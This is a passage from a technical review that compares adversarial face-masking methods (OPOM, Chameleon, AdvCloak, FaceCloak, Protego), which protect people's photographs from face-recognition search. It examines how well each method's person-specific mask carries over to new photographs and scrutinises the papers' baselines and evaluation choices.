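Since the network stays the same, the gains come from better performance on new images. Aggregation adds about 17 points when fitting images are scarce and only about 3 when they are plentiful. A face mask is fitted to only ten photographs, so this is the best available evidence that accumulation could improve individual universality. However, these masks are designed to work for everyone rather than for one person, and the images show a thousand kinds of object.

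The gain might come from faster progress rather than less overfitting. With 500 images, the ordinary method takes only 80 steps here, so its mask may again be unfinished. In a test with masks fitted on two networks at once and 500 images, momentum raised the ordinary method's average from 37.2% to 54.3% but didn't help aggregation, which scored 65.8% without it and 65.0% with it. This suggests that the ordinary method was progressing too slowly. The share of the 500 fitting images that each mask fooled would help to distinguish the two explanations, because an overfitted mask would fool a much larger share of those images than of new ones, while an unfinished mask would do badly on both.

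Before each update, Zhang and colleagues' own method slightly changes the network's weights and the images so that the network classifies the unmasked images more confidently, then fits the mask against this harder case. It also replaces sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each mask value. With 500 images, it comes within 4 points of its own result with 10,000. Much of the loss that seemed to come from having too few images therefore came from how earlier methods used them. On one network, the method took 2 hours 21 minutes, against 1 hour 29 minutes for aggregation, though a user would need to fit the mask only once. The paper doesn't test the method on face recognition.

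Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on their face masks lying at flatter optima, but they didn't measure whether they do. This could be checked simply by adding small random changes to finished masks and measuring how much protection each mask loses on the photographs it was fitted to. If accumulation works as they suggest, masks made with it should lose less protection than OPOM's.

Even a positive result would leave the main question open, because research on flat optima for image-specific masks has mostly linked them to transfer between models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found experimentally that flatter optima transfer better, but acknowledges that this lacks a theoretical explanation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) describes two ways to seek such optima. One maximises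 the lowest value of the attack objective among nearby masks, and the other penalises steep slopes around the mask.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) shows theoretically that flatness helps if the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. It also found that, with several dissimilar surrogates, searching for the worst nearby mask separately on each model works better than one search across all of them. Photographs of one person in different poses might need separate searches for the same reason, but this is speculation.

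### P3-Mask and a team of surrogates

Chow and colleagues fit their masks differently. They call the mask P3-Mask and the system that makes it Chameleon. Wang and colleagues, including Chow, use the name Chameleon in later work.

Chameleon takes four photographs at a time, averages their gradients and makes one sign step. Liu and colleagues warn against this kind of small-batch fitting with signs, but Chameleon's steps are much smaller. A mask value needs 63 steps to go from zero to the limit, compared with 8 in OPOM, so a wrong sign in one step does less damage. Chameleon also takes many more steps, about 1,100 with 89 fitting photographs and 50 passes. No published test compares this procedure with accumulation on the same photographs, surrogates and budget.

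To control visibility, Chameleon adds a penalty based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two images look to people, which is 1 for identical images. The penalty is

λ · max( (1 − SSIM)/2 − ω, 0 ),

where ω is 0.03 and the software adjusts the weight λ automatically. A masked photograph with an SSIM of 0.95 incurs no penalty, because (1 − 0.95)/2 is only 0.025. The penalty starts when SSIM falls below 0.94. In an example with the same maximum pixel change for both methods, Chameleon's photograph had an SSIM of 0.949 and OPOM's had 0.884.

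Chameleon also fits each mask using an ensemble of surrogate models that make different mistakes. To score an ensemble, Chow and colleagues collect validation photographs that each model fails to recognise and check how often the other models fail on them too. Ensembles whose failures overlap less score higher. The best pair among eight models combined an EfficientNet and a ResNet50 trained on different data.

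Masks made with the most diverse pair of surrogate models protected people in 96.3% of tests, averaged over all eight models, compared with 72.6% for the least diverse pair. Both pairs reached 100% on their own two surrogates, and the photographs were the same in both cases, so the more diverse pair produced masks that transferred better to other models.

The 100% figures are more informative about individual universality. Chow and colleagues put masked photographs of ten celebrities in a gallery with 48,368 pictures of other people, then searched it with 123 unmasked photographs of the celebrities. Of the masked photographs, 903 had been used to fit the masks and 257 had not. The paper doesn't report separate results for the two groups, but a search counts as protected only if its best match is a stranger. Protection was 100% when the target was one of the pair's own surrogates, so none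 of the 257 unseen photographs was the best match in any of those searches.

This is a strong result for new photographs on known models, but the conditions made it easier to achieve. Each mask was fitted to 78 to 113 photographs of the person instead of ten, and could change pixel values by about 16 instead of 8. The test also doesn't show that the mask hid every unseen photograph. The gallery held so many other pictures of the same person that a profile might never have been the best match, even without a mask.

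Protection was less complete with a team of three surrogates, as 9 of the 123 searches on one of them still found the right person. On the six models unknown to the best pair, average protection ranged from 90.7% to 97.4%, but for two of the celebrities it fell to 72.7% on one model, where 3 of 11 searches found the right person. Unseen photographs made up 22% of the celebrities' gallery pictures. If they accounted for a much larger share of the matches that exposed someone, the masks would be weaker on new photographs, but the paper doesn't report which pictures were matched.

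Chow and colleagues also report that Chameleon outperforms OPOM by a large margin on unfamiliar models. Part of the difference comes from image processing rather than new photographs. Chameleon accounts for resizing and rounding of pixel values when it fits the mask, while these operations can cut OPOM's success rate by 33%. Wang and colleagues retested both methods on 20 celebrities and found that they work well when only one of the two photographs being compared has a mask, but not when both do.

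## Mask generators trained on other people's photographs

Most of the methods described so far compute a mask from the user's own photographs alone, so they can allow only for the poses and lighting in those photographs. Other people's photographs might supply the missing poses and lighting, because turning the head or moving the lamp changes most faces in similar ways. A network trained on photographs of thousands of people from many angles could, in principle, be given ten frontal photographs of someone new and produce a mask that also works in profile. *AdvCloak* trains such a network, called a generator, to turn a photograph into a pattern of pixel changes.

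### How the training works

The training photographs come from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people. Training begins with 50,000 of them in random order, regardless of who is in them. The generator makes a separate pattern for each photograph and learns to move that photograph's embedding as far as it can. This method, called image-specific training in the paper, produces patterns that depend heavily on the original photograph and don't work well on others.

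Person-specific training then continues with 3,000 people and 16 photographs of each. The generator makes a pattern G(X_i) for every photograph X_i of one person, and the person's mask is the average:

Δ = (1/n) Σ G(X_i).

The software adds this averaged mask to all 16 photographs, and training adjusts the generator until the mask works on all of them. Averaging preserves the changes that the patterns share and weakens the rest. If half the patterns raise a pixel value by 8 and the other half lower it by 8, the mask leaves that value unchanged. Reacting to a shadow in one picture therefore does little to improve the mask, while a pattern that also suits the person's other pictures improves it more.

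Each photograph contributes only a sixteenth of the mask it receives, so this is close to the real task, in which the new photograph contributes nothing. AdvCloak could match that task exactly by leaving each photograph out of its own mask, but it doesn't. Its person-specific training also uses a learning rate 5,000 times smaller than before, so it only fine-tunes the generator.

The training loss has three parts:

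L = L_GAN + λ_norm L_norm + λ_adv L_adv.

L_GAN keeps the masked photographs looking natural. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a photograph is an unmasked original. L_GAN is the average of log D(X) + log(1 − D(X + Δ)). Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this average and the generator to lower it by making masked photographs that D rates as likely originals.

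L_norm is max(ε, ‖Δ‖₂), where the L2 norm ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Shrinking a mask therefore lowers L_norm only while its L2 norm is above ε.

L_adv is the distance the mask moves the embeddings, averaged over the person's photographs. It is measured either from the embedding of each original photograph or from the person's feature subspace, as in OPOM. The paper's formula adds this distance to a loss that the generator minimises, which would favour masks that don't move the embeddings. According to the text, training increases the distance, so the sign must be a mistake. The weight λ_norm is 1 throughout, and λ_adv rises from 10 to 15 for person-specific training.

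A user downloads the trained generator, runs it on about ten photographs and averages the outputs. This takes 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.81 for OPOM, because it requires no gradients, surrogate model or search for the nearest point of a hull. The more important benefit is that the photographs can stay on the user's own device, since saving under three seconds once per person hardly matters. The paper's claim that OPOM inevitably requires an upload is too strong, because surrogate models are freely available and anyone with a capable computer could run OPOM at home.

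### Most of the lead over OPOM is on unfamiliar architectures

The table gives top-1 protection rates from *AdvCloak*, in percent, for the convex-hull versions of both methods, with an ArcFace surrogate and every mask scaled to an L2 norm of 1,200.

| Target model | OPOM, Commons | AdvCloak, Commons | AdvCloak's lead, Commons | AdvCloak's lead, Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 83.0 | 81.1 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
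| SFace | 77.9 | 79.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| CosFace | 71.3 | 75.9 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| SENet | 74.3 | 79.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| MobileNet | 64.4 | 83.7 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| Inception-ResNet | 56.8 | 79.0 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Average | 71.3 | 79.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

AdvCloak's lead looks like a gain in transferability. All six targets receive the same photographs of the same people, so masks that simply worked better on new photographs should do better against every target. But the lead averages 15.7 points on the three targets that differ from the surrogates in architecture and only 1.3 points on the three that differ in training objective. The architecture group supplies about nine tenths of the total lead on Privacy-Commons and more than four fifths on Privacy-Celebrities.

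The difference between the two collections supports the same conclusion. If celebrities are harder to protect because their photographs vary more, a method with better individual universality should narrow the gap, but the gap here is 13.3 points for OPOM and 13.4 for AdvCloak.

Neither argument proves that individual universality stayed the same. The generator never optimises against the user's own photographs, so its masks may be weaker than OPOM's on those photographs but lose less on new ones, and the two effects could cancel on the ArcFace target. Testing both methods on fitting photographs and new ones, with the surrogate as the target, would show whether they cancel. The evidence is also less clear with the Softmax surrogate, where AdvCloak leads on every target, by between 6.5 points on SENet and 28.9 on Inception-ResNet, so a gain on new photographs is also possible.

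Comparing masks at equal L2 norm also favours the generator somewhat. OPOM's masks change nearly every value by close to 8, which gives an L2 norm of up to about 1,550, so the comparison scales them down after fitting, by up to about a fifth, to meet the limit of 1,200. At full size, OPOM averages 76.5% on Privacy-Commons, and AdvCloak's lead drops from 8.5 points to 3.3. A generator can also concentrate its changes. Within the same limit, it could change the values in a quarter of the crop by about 12 each if it left the rest unchanged. But size can't explain the results on the least familiar architectures, because even at full size OPOM reaches only 63.2% on Inception-ResNet and 70.5% on MobileNet.

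Optimisation can achieve similar transfer without a generator. When Zhong and Deng added momentum and DFANet to OPOM, again at full size, the combination averaged 79.9% on the three other architectures, compared with AdvCloak's 80.8%, and 87.0% on the three other training objectives, compared with AdvCloak's 78.7%. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods at equal size, or used DFANet while training a generator.

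AdvCloak's test on commercial services also involves unfamiliar models. The average similarity score on Microsoft's service fell from 0.8136 to 0.3336 with masks from a generator trained against two surrogates, for 50 people with five test photographs each. AdvCloak added a surrogate with different training data to improve transfer, so the result is weak evidence about new photographs.

### What person-specific training adds

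AdvFaces+ helps isolate the effect of person-specific training. Like AdvCloak, it averages a generator's patterns, but its generator, AdvFaces, was not trained to make that average work. The table compares AdvFaces+ with the plain version of AdvCloak, which has no hull, again with an ArcFace surrogate.

| Target model | AdvFaces+, Commons | AdvCloak, Commons | Gain, Commons | Gain, Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
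| ArcFace | 75.1 | 80.1 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| SFace | 73.0 | 78.0 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| CosFace | 69.3 | 74.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| SENet | 74.5 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| MobileNet | 77.0 | 82.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Inception-ResNet | 71.2 | 77.4 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 78.4 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

This time the gain is nearly the same on every target, familiar or not, as expected if the masks work better on new photographs. It is also similar across surrogates, ranging from 2.7 to 6.2 points over all 18 combinations of surrogate and target on Privacy-Commons. The larger gain on celebrities is also consistent with this explanation, although there were more failures to remove for them. Person-specific training eliminates about a fifth of the failures in both collections.

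AdvFaces+ reaches 71.2% on Inception-ResNet, compared with 56.8% for OPOM's convex hull, so the advantage on unfamiliar architectures exists before any person-specific training. It seems to come from a generator that takes the photograph as input. Using a generator doesn't guarantee this advantage, since GAP, which produces one mask for everyone, drops from 35.0% on the ArcFace target to 15.8% on Inception-ResNet.

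The three targets that differ only in training objective give a rough estimate of the gain in individual universality, because transfer matters least for them. The figures are percentages averaged over these three targets.

| Method | Commons | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| FI-UAP | 72.9 | 55.0 |
| AdvFaces+ | 72.5 | 55.5 |
| OPOM, convex hull | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| AdvCloak, plain | 77.6 | 64.2 |
| AdvCloak, convex hull | 78.7 | 65.1 |

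Averaging a generator's patterns does about as well as FI-UAP's gradient steps. Person-specific training then adds 5 points on Privacy-Commons and 9 on Privacy-Celebrities. Adding the convex hull to FI-UAP adds nearly as much, 4.5 and 7 points, but adding it to AdvCloak adds only about 1 point. Learning from 3,000 other people and describing the user's region from ten photographs therefore seem to fix largely the same weakness. This counts against the idea that other people's photographs can supply what the user's own are missing, because the hull contains no information about poses absent from the user's photographs.

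This estimate uses AdvFaces+ as an approximate substitute for AdvCloak without person-specific training, but AdvFaces has its own training settings. *AdvCloak* includes a closer comparison, in which the later training either continued with one mask per photograph or switched to one mask per person. Switching gave better protection, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain. In another test, leaving out the initial image-specific training reduced protection on all six targets. The paper shows both results only as plots.

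Even with person-specific training, a mask shared across photographs performs well below separate masks for each one. Averaging the masks lowers AdvFaces's score on Privacy-Commons by about 15 points. Person-specific training recovers 5 of these, and the convex hull another 1.4. Part of the remaining 8-point loss must be due to using a fixed pattern at all, and training on other people cannot remove that part.

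### Limits of what a generator can learn

The generator makes a pattern from each photograph separately, and the patterns are then averaged. If a user's ten photographs were all taken under the same lamp, the generator can't detect this and correct for it, so it relies on what it learned about lamps from the training photographs. The number of photographs a user supplies still matters, because averaging more patterns reduces the effect of details peculiar to one picture. The paper plots AdvCloak's lead over the other methods for different numbers of photographs but doesn't state the values. If the lead were largest with one or two photographs, that would suggest the training data compensates for missing pictures of the user.

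The paper doesn't examine failures either. Grouping a generator's failures by person would be as useful as grouping them by pose. OPOM fits each mask to its user, however unusual the face. A generator relies on the user resembling people it trained on, so it might produce a weaker mask for someone whose age or appearance is rare in CASIA-WebFace.

Privacy-Celebrities could have the opposite problem, because some of its celebrities may also be in CASIA-WebFace. The generator would then have trained on people it was later tested on. Any benefit from this overlap is probably small, because AdvCloak leads OPOM by about the same margin on both collections.

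### Later methods

Since AdvCloak, most work on person-specific masks has gone back to optimising each mask separately. TC-CUAP, the method from *Face image de-identification with class universal perturbations based on triplet constraints*, matches AdvCloak's average on Privacy-Commons and comes within 2 points on Privacy-Celebrities without training on other people's photographs. However, its scaling step gives its masks an L2 norm nearly 30% larger if the limit is 8. Teng and colleagues, who include several of AdvCloak's researchers, also optimise a separate cloak for each person in their 2025 work on image generators.

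*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* reports that FaceCloak, which also optimises each mask, beats AdvCloak by 5.6 points on Privacy-Commons and 14.5 on Privacy-Celebrities with an ArcFace surrogate. It takes AdvCloak's numbers from the AdvCloak paper rather than rerunning the method. Much of the lead on Privacy-Commons comes from FaceCloak's higher perturbation limit in selected regions. With a limit of 8 everywhere, FaceCloak averaged 76.6% there, while AdvCloak's convex-hull version scored between 76.5% and 80.6%, depending on the surrogate.

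More than half of FaceCloak's lead on Privacy-Commons also comes from one target. The table compares FaceCloak's 96.9% on a model that the paper calls IR50 with AdvCloak's 79.0% on Inception-ResNet, which may be a different network. On the other five targets, the lead averages about 3 points.

Generators have moved towards other tasks. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) trains a network that produces a printable adversarial patch in one pass, without new training for each identity. The network builds the patch from one source image and one target image, and uses a diffusion model to make it look natural. AdvCloak also needs no new training for a new person, but it combines several photographs into one mask. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Once-for-all*, propose "person-specific veils" that hide faces in cloud storage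 from human viewers, whereas an adversarial mask is meant to leave what people see unchanged. No generator published in 2025 or 2026 appears to produce one recognition-evading mask per person, so AdvCloak's results remain the main evidence on how much other people's photographs can help.

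## Adding simulated and synthetic photographs of the person

If all of a person's photographs show them from the front, no fitting procedure can compute how a recognition model would respond to that person in profile. Training on other people's photographs seems to help little. Another option is to make more pictures of the person, either by altering the real photographs or by generating new ones.

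### Random changes to real photographs

The usual way to fit a perturbation to altered images is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced for ordinary image classifiers. At each step, the method applies a random transformation, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, to the perturbed image and computes the gradient through that transformation. After many steps, the perturbation works on average over the range of transformations.

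For a person-specific mask, the objective would be

maximise Σ E[ D( f(t(X_i) + Δ), f_X ) ], subject to ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where t is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. The order of operations matters. Athalye and colleagues use t(x + Δ), which transforms the perturbation together with the image. This prepares a mask for what happens after someone has applied it, for example when a website shrinks the picture. A new photograph has its own pose and lighting before the software adds the mask, so to imitate one, the transformation has to come first.

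In one experiment, Athalye and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images to make a classifier give a wrong label they had chosen, then tested each image under 1,000 random transformations. These scaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted it, added noise, and lightened or darkened it by up to 5% of the brightness range. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label for 96.4% of an image's transformed versions.

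Such transformations imitate only a few of the differences between photographs of one face. Alignment already removes most differences in scale, tilt and position, so random scaling and rotation mainly prepare a mask for small alignment errors. Lightening the whole picture imitates a longer exposure but leaves every shadow in place. Mirroring imitates a little more, because it turns light from the left into light from the right and a head turned 15 degrees left into one turned 15 degrees right, though it also mirrors the face. A dark patch over the eyes is a rough substitute for sunglasses.

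No simple transformation can turn the head in a photograph, because the face has depth and the original doesn't show the part of the cheek or ear that should come into view. Such a transformation also can't add teeth to a smile if the original doesn't show them.

A related technique, input diversity, randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient steps. Researchers use it mainly to improve transfer between models. It changes only the size and position of the face in the image, so it should do little to help a mask work with new poses or lighting.

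To cover other viewpoints, Athalye and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of objects from many angles. They perturbed the surface colours of ten objects, with 20 target labels for each, and the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. A face mask would do less well, because the turtle's pattern turns with its surface, while a person-specific mask stays at the same pixel positions when the face turns.

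Athalye and colleagues also note that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of transformations, and that a wider range generally needs a larger perturbation. With the perturbation limit fixed at 8, fitting a mask to profiles as well as frontal faces could therefore weaken it on the frontal ones. If most of the test photographs are frontal, the average protection rate might then fall even though the mask works better on difficult poses.

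### New pictures from a single embedding

Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) built *Arc2Face*, an image generator that needs only the ArcFace embedding of a face as input. They started from Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that ID-Cloak also uses, and retrained it on about 21 million photographs of a million people, then on two smaller collections of high-quality portraits. The text prompt is always the same short description of a photo of a person, with the 512 numbers of the embedding in place of one word.

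The embedding determines whose face appears, and the random starting noise determines most of the rest, including pose, expression and background. The same embedding can therefore produce any number of different pictures. Each picture has pixels and so has its own gradient, unlike a point in OPOM's convex hull.

For 500 faces outside the training data, the generated pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to the embedding they were generated from. They also varied more in pose and expression than pictures from the six other methods that Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues tested.

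Synthetic pictures may still be weak at large poses. The researchers trained a recognition model on half a million synthetic pictures and compared it with a model trained on a similar number of real photographs from CASIA-WebFace. The model trained on synthetic pictures was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate on LFW, a standard test, but 4.6 and 4.7 points less accurate on two tests that compare faces in very different poses. The synthetic pictures may include too few turned heads, or they may look less like the person when the head turns. Age also seems to matter, since the gap was 3.9 points on one of two tests with large age differences.

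Users of Arc2Face can choose the pose and expression of each picture. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues did this by combining it with ControlNet, an add-on for diffusion models, and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the face.

If the original photograph is blurred or taken from the side, its embedding may describe the person poorly, and every picture generated from it would share the error. A user with several photographs could still benefit from supplying them, because averaging their embeddings may improve the likeness, according to Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues.

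### How FaceCloak computes a mask

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* was the first work to use synthetic pictures for person-specific masks, as far as its researchers know. Its system, FaceCloak, works as follows:

1. Compute the ArcFace embedding of the user's photograph and generate eight pictures from it with Arc2Face.
2. Search a gallery for the face nearest to this embedding, G⁺, and the face farthest from it, G⁻. These are the anchors.
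3. Add the current mask Δ to each synthetic picture S_i and compute the loss

(1/n) Σ ( ‖f(S_i + Δ) − f(G⁻)‖ − ‖f(S_i + Δ) − f(G⁺)‖ ).

4. Move every mask value by 2 in the direction that lowers the loss, cut it to its limit, and return to step 3, for ten steps in all.

Lowering the loss moves the masked pictures towards the distant anchor and away from the near one. The formula doesn't include the user's own embedding, so the mask moves the face away from the user only because the near anchor resembles the user and the distant one doesn't.

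The limit is 8 for most pixel values, but three mechanisms concentrate the mask on particular places. The first, which *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* calls region stickers, is a set of boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth where the limit is 32. The second, a high-pass mask, finds fine detail such as hair and eyebrows by subtracting a blurred copy of the photograph from the original. The limit is also 32 in these areas, where people are less likely to notice noise. The third, learned attention, multiplies each mask value by a weight that the software adjusts during fitting. If a mask starts at zero, ten steps of 2 can take a value only to 20, so it can reach 32 only where this weight enlarges it.

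Two of these mechanisms suit a single photograph better than a set of them. Noise hidden in the hairline of one photograph may fall on a smooth forehead in another. The stickers line up with frontal faces, but the nose can move partly out of its box when the head turns.

The stickers add protection but don't necessarily improve individual universality. To first order, doubling every change doubles the drop in similarity, both for this mask and for an image-specific one. The ratio between the two drops, which measures how well a mask carries over to a new photograph, therefore stays the same.

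### Why more synthetic pictures stop helping

The FaceCloak researchers varied the number of synthetic pictures and measured average top-1 protection over six target models:

| Synthetic pictures | Average protection, % | ArcFace target, % | IR50 target, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.8 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 90.1 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| 16 | 76.6 | 82.7 | 94.1 |
| 32 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 93.9 |
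| 64 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |

The average rises by 6.2 points between two pictures and eight, then stays within two points. These later differences mean little, because the average moved about as much when the researchers changed the number of fitting steps, from 75.0% with 10 steps to 76.2% with 12 and 74.3% with 16. Although the average barely changed, going from 16 pictures to 64 lowered protection by 6 points on the ArcFace target and raised it by 2 on IR50.

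The benefit of adding photographs should flatten somewhat. In the simple model of overfitting described earlier, with an invented correlation of 0.30 between the gradients of two photographs, a mask fitted to two photographs has 68% of the effect on new photographs that a mask fitted to unlimited photographs would have. With eight photographs the figure is 88%, and with 16 it is 93%. After that, little overfitting remains, and most of the loss comes from photographs that need different masks.

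The plateau could also mean that Arc2Face has stopped adding useful variety. Sixty-four pictures from one embedding all come from the same range of poses and lighting. If profiles are rare in that range, or don't look enough like the person, generating more pictures won't help the mask work on real profiles. Third, most of the remaining failures may come from unfamiliar models, in which case better pictures of the person can hardly raise the average.

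Comparing synthetic photographs with real ones helps somewhat to choose between these explanations. The researchers fitted masks to eight real or eight synthetic photographs of each person in Privacy-Commons, at several perturbation limits. Real photographs gave slightly better protection when the masks were tested on the surrogate model used to fit them. When the masks were fitted on MobileNet and tested on five other models, real and synthetic photographs protected equally well.

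The test on the surrogate is more informative about individual universality, because only the photographs are new. It suggests that synthetic pictures are a good substitute for real ones but miss something. A person's real photographs may come from the same few albums as the test photographs and share their lighting, glasses and haircuts, which Arc2Face cannot reproduce from an embedding. That advantage would fade for photographs taken years later. Alternatively, the real photographs may contain more of the variety that any new picture would have.

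The equal results on other models fit the third explanation, that many of the remaining failures are failures to transfer between models. Those failures would make a small advantage of real photographs hard to see. They also make the plateau weak evidence about individual universality, since it is an average over several target models.

These tests don't show how much the synthetic pictures add to the user's one real photograph. The smallest number tested was two. The comparisons also don't include a mask fitted to the original photograph alone, or to random transformations of it. If simple transformations did almost as well, there would be little reason to use a large image generator.

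Researchers could use ControlNet to test whether too little variety in the pictures limits protection. They could fit one set of masks to eight pictures with random poses and another to eight pictures that include profiles, then test both on real turned faces with the surrogate as the target. If the second set protected turned faces better, at least part of the plateau would be due to the pictures, not to the use of a fixed pattern.

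### How much of the lead comes from larger changes

FaceCloak's main result is an average top-1 protection rate of 85.4% on Privacy-Commons with an ArcFace surrogate. The paper puts this 5.6 points above the best earlier method and says that it chose a limit of 8 to allow a fair comparison. But the stickers and the high-pass mask raise that limit to 32 in selected places, and most of the lead depends on them. The following figures are averages over all three surrogates and six targets:

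| Version of FaceCloak | Top-1 protection on Privacy-Commons, % |
|---|---|
| Limit of 8 everywhere | 76.6 |
| With stickers | 85.8 |
| With stickers and learned attention | 86.6 |
| With all three mechanisms | 86.8 |

The stickers account for 9.2 of the 10.2 points. They may help because the eyes, nose and mouth matter most for recognition, or because larger changes do more anywhere on the face. Separating these explanations would require allowing equally large changes in boxes of the same size elsewhere on the face. When the researchers tested eight overall limits on the size of the changes, average protection rose from 67.0% at the smallest limit to 85.6% at the largest, so larger changes alone may explain much of the gain.

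If the boxes covered a fifth of an aligned crop and every value in them changed by 32, the mask's L2 norm would be about 3,100, twice that of an OPOM mask that changes every value by 8. The researchers' test of image quality shows the trade-off more fairly. At a structural similarity of 0.95, close to that of the Chameleon example, masks transferred to other models still protected people in nearly 70% of tests.

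### Problems with the baselines

The FaceCloak paper takes its results for the 11 competing methods from earlier papers instead of testing them on its own photographs and models. The OPOM rows it lists under an ArcFace surrogate are for a Softmax surrogate, and they exactly match the figures Zhong and Deng published for it. With the correct rows, FaceCloak's lead over the convex hull falls from 11.2 points to 8.9.

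The rows for the other two surrogates understate OPOM's performance by more. They match the results in *AdvCloak*, which tested scaled-down masks. In these rows, OPOM's convex hull averages 67.2% with CosFace and 66.8% with Softmax, compared with 73.7% and 74.2% in Zhong and Deng's own tests. The FaceCloak comparison therefore includes OPOM's Softmax results twice, once with full-size masks, mislabeled as ArcFace, and once with scaled-down masks, labeled correctly.

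The comparison also leaves out the strongest versions of OPOM. Zhong and Deng had already combined it with momentum and DFANet, and gradient accumulation later brought the average with an ArcFace surrogate above 90%. The next table shows the effect of the first omission, using average top-1 rates on Privacy-Commons, in percent. It excludes the sixth target because FaceCloak's IR50 may not be the Inception-ResNet model that the earlier papers used.

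| Method | ArcFace surrogate | CosFace surrogate | Softmax surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceCloak | 83.2 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| OPOM, convex hull | 79.2 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| OPOM with momentum and DFANet | 85.7 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| AdvCloak, convex hull | 79.9 | 77.1 | 80.9 |

With the ArcFace surrogate, OPOM with these two additions does better than FaceCloak, even though OPOM changes no pixel value by more than 8. FaceCloak leads by about 1 point with CosFace and 6 with Softmax. With the same limit of 8, FaceCloak averages 76.6% over all surrogates and all six targets, compared with 74.8% for OPOM's convex hull and 80.4% for OPOM with both additions. All these comparisons are approximate, because target models with the same name may have been trained differently.

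P3-Mask, another person-specific method, is missing from these tables altogether. Chow and colleagues published it in 2024, and three of the four researchers also worked on FaceCloak. The FaceCloak paper describes P3-Mask as person-specific but compares the two only in a test of image-specific methods, where both had to change the outcome of a one-to-one face comparison. That result doesn't show which works better on new photographs of the same person.

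### Differences in the tests

FaceCloak's gallery rule is stricter than Zhong and Deng's, because it puts all the person's other photographs in the gallery at once instead of one at a time. A masked probe passes the FaceCloak test only if the best-matching stranger ranks above every one of those photographs, so it would also pass each of Zhong and Deng's tests with the same photographs, strangers and model. FaceCloak's rate under Zhong and Deng's rule would therefore be at least as high as the published one. The difference could be large. If masked probes passed each of four single-photograph tests 85% of the time, independently, they would pass all four only 52% of the time. The results are not actually independent, so the difference would be smaller.

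The anchors may give FaceCloak an advantage over OPOM in the test. The paper uses the same symbol for the gallery that supplies the anchors and the test gallery. If these are the same gallery, the mask pulls the face towards a stranger who is known to be in it and can rank first. OPOM doesn't use this information, and an ordinary user couldn't search the gallery of PimEyes or Clearview AI for the most distant face.

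The celebrity results are even harder to compare because they come from different people. Zhong and Deng left out anyone in MS-Celeb-1M, while FaceCloak takes its 500 celebrities from that dataset. Its results table still uses the name Privacy-Celebrities and lists the older methods' scores beside FaceCloak's.

FaceCloak's figures for celebrities are also inconsistent with each other. In the main comparison, its average over the three surrogates is 81.0% for top-1 and 75.5% for top-5. In the component test, the version with a limit of 8 everywhere has exactly these scores, while the complete system scores 87.5% and 83.3%. The two tables match on Privacy-Commons. The main celebrity table most likely shows the version without stickers, attention or high-pass mask, but the labels in the component test could also be wrong.

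If the first explanation is right, FaceCloak protects celebrities slightly better than ordinary people, by 4.4 points with a limit of 8 everywhere and by 0.7 points in full, whereas the convex-hull masks of OPOM and AdvCloak did worse on celebrities, by about 17 and 13 points with an ArcFace surrogate. Synthetic pictures with varied poses and lighting might be especially useful for people whose real photographs vary a lot. But the celebrities are different people, and the gallery may hold fewer photographs of each, so the reversal isn't evidence that synthetic pictures solved the problem.

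### The case for synthetic pictures

The errors in the baselines don't affect the comparison between real and synthetic pictures, because the researchers made both sets of masks with the same system and tested them the same way. One photograph and a generator can evidently replace eight real photographs with little or no loss, at least on the kinds of pictures in Privacy-Commons. This is useful for someone who has few photographs or doesn't want to send many to a server.

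It is much less clear that FaceCloak protects people better than the best earlier masks. OPOM's convex hull and gradient accumulation can use any set of pictures, so they could also use synthetic ones, but nobody appears to have tried this.

The comparison would be fairly easy to repeat, because the code is public in git-disl's *FaceCloak* repository, which also links to the researchers' split of the photographs into probes and galleries. Someone could run OPOM with accumulation on the same people and models, with a limit of 8 for every method and anchors from a separate gallery. Labelling the probes by pose and lighting would then show whether the synthetic pictures help with the photographs on which masks usually fail.

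## Masks that follow the pose and expression of the face

Extra photographs, real or synthetic, give the fitting procedure examples of turned faces, but the finished mask still changes the same pixels in every picture. Protego, a system by Wang and colleagues, computes one pattern per person, as OPOM does, but stores it on a flattened map of the face instead of on the pixels of a cropped photograph. The software then bends the pattern to fit the pose and expression in each new photograph, without further optimisation.

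### A texture on a flattened face

A UV map is a flat layout of a curved surface, like a map of the world. Its axes are called U and V because X, Y and Z already denote positions in space. *CUPID* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, points out that landmarks such as the nose tip have the same UV coordinates whatever the person's identity, expression or pose.

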